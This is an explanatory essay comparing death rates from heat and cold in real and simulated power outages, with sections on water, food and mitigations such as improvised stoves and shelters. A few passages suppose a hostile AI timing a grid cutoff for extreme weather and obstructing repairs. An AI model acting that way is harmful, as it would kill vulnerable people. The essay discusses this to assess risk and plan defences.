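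GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, which is about people misusing AI rather than AI acting on its own, estimates that an attack would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week to do $100 billion of damage. That is about 10,000 times the disruption of any cyberattack on a grid so far. Such an outage would kill 3,800 people at the Texan rate of 3.8 deaths per 100,000, which followed less than two days without power, and 44,000 at the Paris region's rate in August 2003.

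### Two attacks on heating

People have already used cyberattacks to try to cut off heating. In January 2024, an attack stopped the heating in more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv, in western Ukraine. In December 2025, during one of the coldest weeks of the year, attackers targeted a combined heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million people in Poland, but the plant kept running. An opinion article published by CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, reports both outcomes and mentions no deaths.

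A small number of deaths in Lviv would have gone unnoticed. If each building housed 250 people, as in Kyiv, about 150,000 people lost their heat. At the death rate in Texas, about six of them would have died from the loss of heat, roughly as many as die on an ordinary day in a Ukrainian population of that size.

### Research on losing electricity everywhere

Most of the researchers who have thought hardest about a very long, very wide outage work with ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) consider the loss of a tenth of the world's industry and of nearly all of it. They expect people to need shelter and water first and food slightly later, since the world has only a few months of food in storage. They think the loss of industry is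 unlikely to directly cause extinction.

The survey asked people at a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, how much of humanity's long-term potential a global loss of industry would destroy, not how many people would die. The average answer was 16%, while one of the paper's four authors estimated 7%. These figures are opinions, and the respondents had just heard a presentation on the subject.

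The paper also mentions that people might shut down the world's electricity themselves to stop a rogue AI, in which case the defence would cause the deaths from heat and cold. People planning such a shutdown could at least warn the public, stock shelters and perhaps wait for mild weather.

It is hard to find a natural event that would cut off energy to the whole world. *Global transformer overheating from geomagnetic storms* estimates that even a once-in-10,000-years solar storm would leave only about 1% of people in Europe and North America without power for months or years. The estimate covers only overheated transformers and assumes utilities have spares for a third of them.

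### The cases side by side

The table lists Spain's blackout in mild weather first, then the hot-weather cases, then the cold-weather ones. Within the hot and cold groups, real cases come first, in date order, followed by simulated ones. Counted deaths come from death certificates or hospitals, estimated deaths from statistics, and simulated deaths from computer models. Rates are deaths per 100,000 residents, except for Texas (per 100,000 people who lost power) and nursing homes (per 100,000 residents of the affected homes).

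| Case | Weather | Length | Housing | Deaths per 100,000 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | Mild | About 10 hours | All kinds | 0.35 | Estimated |
| France, 2003 | Highs of 36–37 °C | About 10 hot days, power on | Few homes with air conditioning | 25 (Paris region 44) | Estimated |
| New York, 2003 | Highs above 32 °C | Up to 28 hours | Many tall blocks | 1.1 | Estimated |
| Karachi, 2015 | High of 44.8 °C, humid | Repeated cuts over 10 days | Few homes with air conditioning | About 6 | Counted |
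| Florida nursing homes, 2017 | Highs of 32–33 °C | Varied | Nursing homes | About 210 | Estimated |
| Tokyo area, 2019 | Daily mean of 28 °C | Over 12 hours | Over 90% with air conditioning | About 1 | Estimated |
| Atlanta | 25–36 °C | Up to 5 days | 94% with central air conditioning | 1.4 | Simulated |
| Detroit | 22–35 °C | Up to 5 days | 53% with central air conditioning | 31 | Simulated |
| Phoenix | 32–45 °C | Up to 5 days | 99% with central air conditioning | 917 (more plausibly 20 to 200) | Simulated |
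| Montérégie, Quebec, 1998 | 0 °C, then down to −20 °C | 2 to 4 weeks | Electric or oil heating, many wood stoves | 24 | Estimated |
| Southern China, 2008 | Mean of 1.5 °C | 26.5 cold days, some power cuts | Few homes with heating | 17 to 19 | Estimated |
| Texas, 2021 | Below freezing | 42 hours on average | Mostly electric heating, thin insulation | 3.8 | Estimated |
| Texas nursing homes, 2021 | Below freezing | Unknown | Nursing homes | About 500 | Estimated |
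| Ekibastuz, 2022 | −25 to −30 °C | Over a week | Blocks with district heating | No data | None |
| Berlin, 2026 | Around or below freezing | Up to 4½ days | All kinds | None reported | News reports |
| Kyiv, 2026 | Down to −20 °C | About 8 days on average | Blocks with district heating | 12 to 43 | Roughly estimated |
| Minneapolis | Mean of −15 °C | 7 days | Detached houses | 3 (probably far too low) | Simulated |

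The simulated rates for Phoenix and Minneapolis differ by a factor of about 300, mainly because the two teams used different methods, so single rows are a poor basis for comparing the dangers of heat and cold.

Dividing the real tolls by the length of exposure gives a better comparison. France had about 2.5 deaths per 100,000 people for each day of severe heat. In the cold cases, the daily rate was 0.7 in southern China, about 1 in Montérégie, 2.2 in Texas and between 1.5 and 5 in Kyiv. The French rate falls within the range of the cold cases, so in these disasters a day of severe heat and a day in a cold home were about equally dangerous to a whole population.

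### Do hot places that depend on air conditioning have most to fear?

People have fewer defences against heat than against cold. Someone in a freezing flat can put on more clothes, share a bed or light a fire, and manufacturers rate some sleeping bags for −20 °C. No garment cools a person when the air is hotter than the skin. People then rely mainly on sweat, water and shade, and in humid heat sweat stops helping, even for the young.

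A blackout also has a larger effect where air conditioning is common, because homes warm from 24 °C to near the outdoor temperature within a day or two. American evidence suggests that air conditioning prevents about three-quarters of heat deaths. A corrected estimate for Phoenix is 20 to 200 deaths per 100,000 after only five days, which could be several times the rate in the Paris region in 2003.

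No real blackout has shown how many people would die in a long loss of cooling during extreme heat. New York and the Tokyo area had about one extra death per 100,000 people, but New York's outage lasted about a day and neither place had extreme heat. The argument for a much higher toll therefore depends on simulations, deaths among homeless people in the desert, and deaths in France, where homes had no cooling to begin with.

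In hot countries, a blackout would cut off air conditioning for only a minority of people. Where most homes have only fans, as in Pakistan, people would lose less cooling but might run out of water. The danger would also depend on the building, since a sealed glass tower would be far more dangerous than a shaded house whose windows open on both sides.

The danger will grow as the climate warms. Stone and colleagues repeated their blackout simulation for later heatwaves, using a pessimistic scenario of very high greenhouse gas emissions and keeping the population fixed. In Detroit, whose estimate is the least doubtful of the three, simulated deaths were 58% higher in the 2050s and almost four times as high in the 2080s.

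### Would cold kill more because repairs take longer?

Severe heat usually lasts days or a couple of weeks, although Phoenix had a month of it in 2023. Winter lasts for months. If a day of each is about equally dangerous, cold will kill more people in any outage that lasts through the season.

Cold also bursts pipes, which delays the return of heating, as happened in Ekibastuz and Kyiv. A failed gas network would take weeks or months to restore. Heat strains transformers and power lines, but it does not ruin the plumbing of a whole apartment block. Deaths from cold continue for weeks after the heating returns.

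Cold countries may be less vulnerable than their climate suggests, because people there are better prepared. Wood stoves, winter clothing and the chance to move to a heated home probably helped keep deaths from hypothermia rare in Montérégie. But not every home can have a stove. A detached house often has a chimney and somewhere to store wood, whereas a family with an electric cooker in a large block has no safe way to heat a cold flat.

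The length of the outage also changes which climate is more dangerous, as the comparison of Finnish and Portuguese homes in the previous section suggests. Places with mild winters and badly insulated homes are at greater risk for the first two or three days, but places with harsh winters are at greater risk after about a week.

Cold would therefore probably kill more people than heat in an outage lasting a whole season. In a single week of the worst weather, heat might kill more, at least where nearly everyone relies on air conditioning. Nobody has data on either situation, so neither conclusion is firm.

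### Would water and food matter more after a few weeks?

People who drink nothing usually die within three to five days, and sooner in severe heat. This makes water more important than temperature in any long outage that stops the pumps. If one person in 1,000 could not get water for a week, about 100 per 100,000 would die, more than twice the highest rate for any real city or region in the table.

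Real outages have rarely led to deaths from thirst, because water trucks, wells, rivers and bottled water have kept people alive. Almost half of Texans on the state's grid lost running water in 2021, but few if any are known to have died of thirst. In a cold place, people with a fire can also melt snow. Melting and warming enough for three litres of water takes about 1.3 megajoules, which a small 2.6-kilowatt stove produces in about eight minutes. In a hot, dry place, people need far more water and have no snow, so a water failure and a heatwave make each other worse.

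A long outage can be deadly even where nobody needs heating, as in Puerto Rico. A month after Hurricane Maria struck in September 2017, less than a fifth of the island's electricity was back. *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* (2024) describes severe suffering from the loss of power and water, especially among vulnerable groups. The official toll is 2,975 excess deaths in six months, or about 90 per 100,000 people, which is about twice the upper estimate for Kyiv. It includes deaths from the storm itself and from interrupted medical care, and the number of exposure deaths is unknown.

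Food becomes critical later. According to the same review, the 2008 ice storm in southern China led to food shortages and higher prices in 11 provinces within weeks, but the rest of the country could still send supplies. In *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) modelled nationwide outages in the United States and found that sharing food fairly might prevent famine after a cyberattack on the grid, whereas a recovery lasting a year could bring widespread famine. Jehn and colleagues (2024) similarly describe the global food trade as able to absorb small disruptions but vulnerable to large ones.

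Hunger also makes cold more dangerous. A resting adult's 100 watts of body heat requires roughly 2,000 kilocalories of food a day. Someone who eats half that for weeks burns their own fat and muscle to stay warm, and so loses insulation.

Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016), in *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled*, are more optimistic about heat and water than about food. They conclude that nearly everyone could have water, shelter and heating in the short and medium term, even after a global loss of electricity. But their solutions include moving people to where the food is, some on ships refitted with sails. Their conclusion describes what is physically possible with good organisation, and frightened people without telephones might manage much less.

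Lack of water and food would kill more people than heat and cold in an outage that lasted months over a wide area. In the first week or two it probably would not, unless the water supply failed completely and nobody could deliver water.

### What a deliberate cutoff would change

Most blackouts miss the worst weather and happen on days when homes stay tolerable. Stone and colleagues defined a heatwave using the hottest 2.5% of days, or about nine days a year. If those days came in two spells, a five-day outage starting on a random date would have about a one in twenty chance of overlapping with either. Storms and overloaded grids make the real chance higher. An AI that meant to do harm could time a cutoff for extreme weather, so this rare combination matters more for planning than its past frequency suggests.

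Unlike an accident, a hostile AI might also keep interfering with repairs, as Russia's repeated attacks did in Kyiv.

The size of the area cut off might matter most, because nearly everything that kept people alive in past outages came from places that still had power. Many Quebecers, for example, moved in with relatives and friends. If 40% of people in Montérégie left and leaving protected them completely, the 24 deaths per 100,000 residents were all among the 60% who stayed, whose death rate was therefore 40 per 100,000. If nobody had been able to leave, the death toll would then have been about two-thirds higher, or more if the people who left were frailer than average. The increase might also be smaller, because crowded homes spread infections and so leaving protects people only partly.

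Quebec and Berlin both relied on crews or equipment from elsewhere. That help would not be available in an outage that covered a continent, because every region would need its own crews, spare parts and diesel. Some hospitals would run short of fuel within hours, as some did in Portugal in 2025.

### Why the rates cannot be scaled up

Multiplying a daily death rate by the length of an outage and the population of the world gives a meaningless estimate, partly because no place has a heatwave or a cold spell for a whole year. For a year-long outage, southern China's rate of 0.7 deaths per 100,000 people a day would give about 21 million deaths, or 0.26% of the world's population. The simulated Phoenix rate of 917 deaths per 100,000 people in five days would give the deaths of two-thirds of humanity.

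The daily death rate would tend to fall because the frailest people die first and survivors learn to keep warm or cool, move in together and find fuel. But it could rise suddenly when the hospitals' diesel runs out, the pipes burst or the last food shops close. Short outages provide almost no evidence about these later events.

The rates also come mostly from rich countries with many old people. In France's 2003 heat wave, people aged 75 and over accounted for 80% of the excess deaths. A country with few people of that age would have a lower rate in the same heat, though its infants and outdoor workers might be at greater risk. A blackout would also have little effect on indoor temperatures in the many homes without heating or air conditioning.

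Exposure alone could not come close to killing everyone. Applying even the inflated Phoenix rate to all 8.1 billion people gives about 74 million deaths. This would be one of the worst disasters in history, but more than 99% of people would survive. Billions live in climates where an unheated home never approaches freezing. In colder places, people survived winters with fires and warm clothes long before gas or electricity, although there were far fewer of them and they had the skills and fuel to do it.

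A cutoff could contribute to a larger catastrophe. Denkenberger and colleagues worry that civilisation might not recover from a long loss of industry and that a later natural disaster could then kill the survivors. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that widespread infrastructure failure would not by itself be an existential catastrophe, and that anyone who claims it would be has to explain why people could not survive, adapt or rebuild. Heat and cold do not explain this, though famine, disease or further attacks by the AI might.

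### What lowers the toll

Heating that works without the grid would save the most lives in a long winter outage. By November, according to CEPA, Ukraine had 182 small plants producing heat independently of the power grid and 239 mobile boilers that could be installed within days. This equipment did not prevent Kyiv from losing heating that winter, but a town with mobile boilers in storage can at least keep a hospital or some apartment blocks warm.

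Most modern homes have no stove or fireplace. In *Be clever or be cold*, Jose, Raxworthy and colleagues tested whether people could make a stove, using hand tools to turn an ordinary electric oven into a wood stove with a sheet-metal chimney. It gave off an average of 2.6 kilowatts of useful heat, which they compare with more than 30 kilowatts for a whole American house in a cold climate. In a home that loses 150 watts per degree, 2.6 kilowatts would keep the temperature about 17 °C above outdoors, and it would be more than enough to heat one closed room.

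The stove design is unproven. Its three tests lasted less than four hours in total, and nobody measured the air indoors. The estimate that the world has enough wood is based on each stove burning for only a tenth of the year. A family that kept a stove going day and night through a five-month winter would need about 2.6 tonnes of wood, four times the amount assumed.

*Heating during a crisis*, from Sweden's public emergency service Krisinformation.se, advises people to gather in one room, hang blankets over the windows, cover the floor with rugs and air the room occasionally if they burn anything. The Virginia Department of Health's *Dangers of Heating Home with Gas Oven* warns that heating a home with a gas oven can cause carbon monoxide poisoning. A battery-powered carbon monoxide alarm is cheap protection for people who will use the oven anyway.

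Heated or cooled shelters need their own generators, fuel and water. Cooling centres in the three cities that Stone and colleagues studied could hold no more than 1 to 2% of residents. People aged 85 and over made up less than 2% of France's population in 2003 but about half of its excess deaths, so a shelter system of that size could protect many of those most likely to die if it kept places for them and sent someone to fetch them. When Stone and colleagues published their study in 2023, the state disaster plans of Arizona, Georgia and Michigan did not list a grid failure during extreme heat as a hazard.

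Many of the people at greatest risk cannot come down the stairs or call for help, so somebody has to visit them. If a district of 100,000 people had 3,000 residents over 75 living alone, 200 volunteers making 15 visits each could see all of them daily, bring water and blankets, and arrange to move anyone whose room was too hot or too cold. The volunteers would need the addresses on paper before the power failed, as Quebec's home-care services found in 1998.
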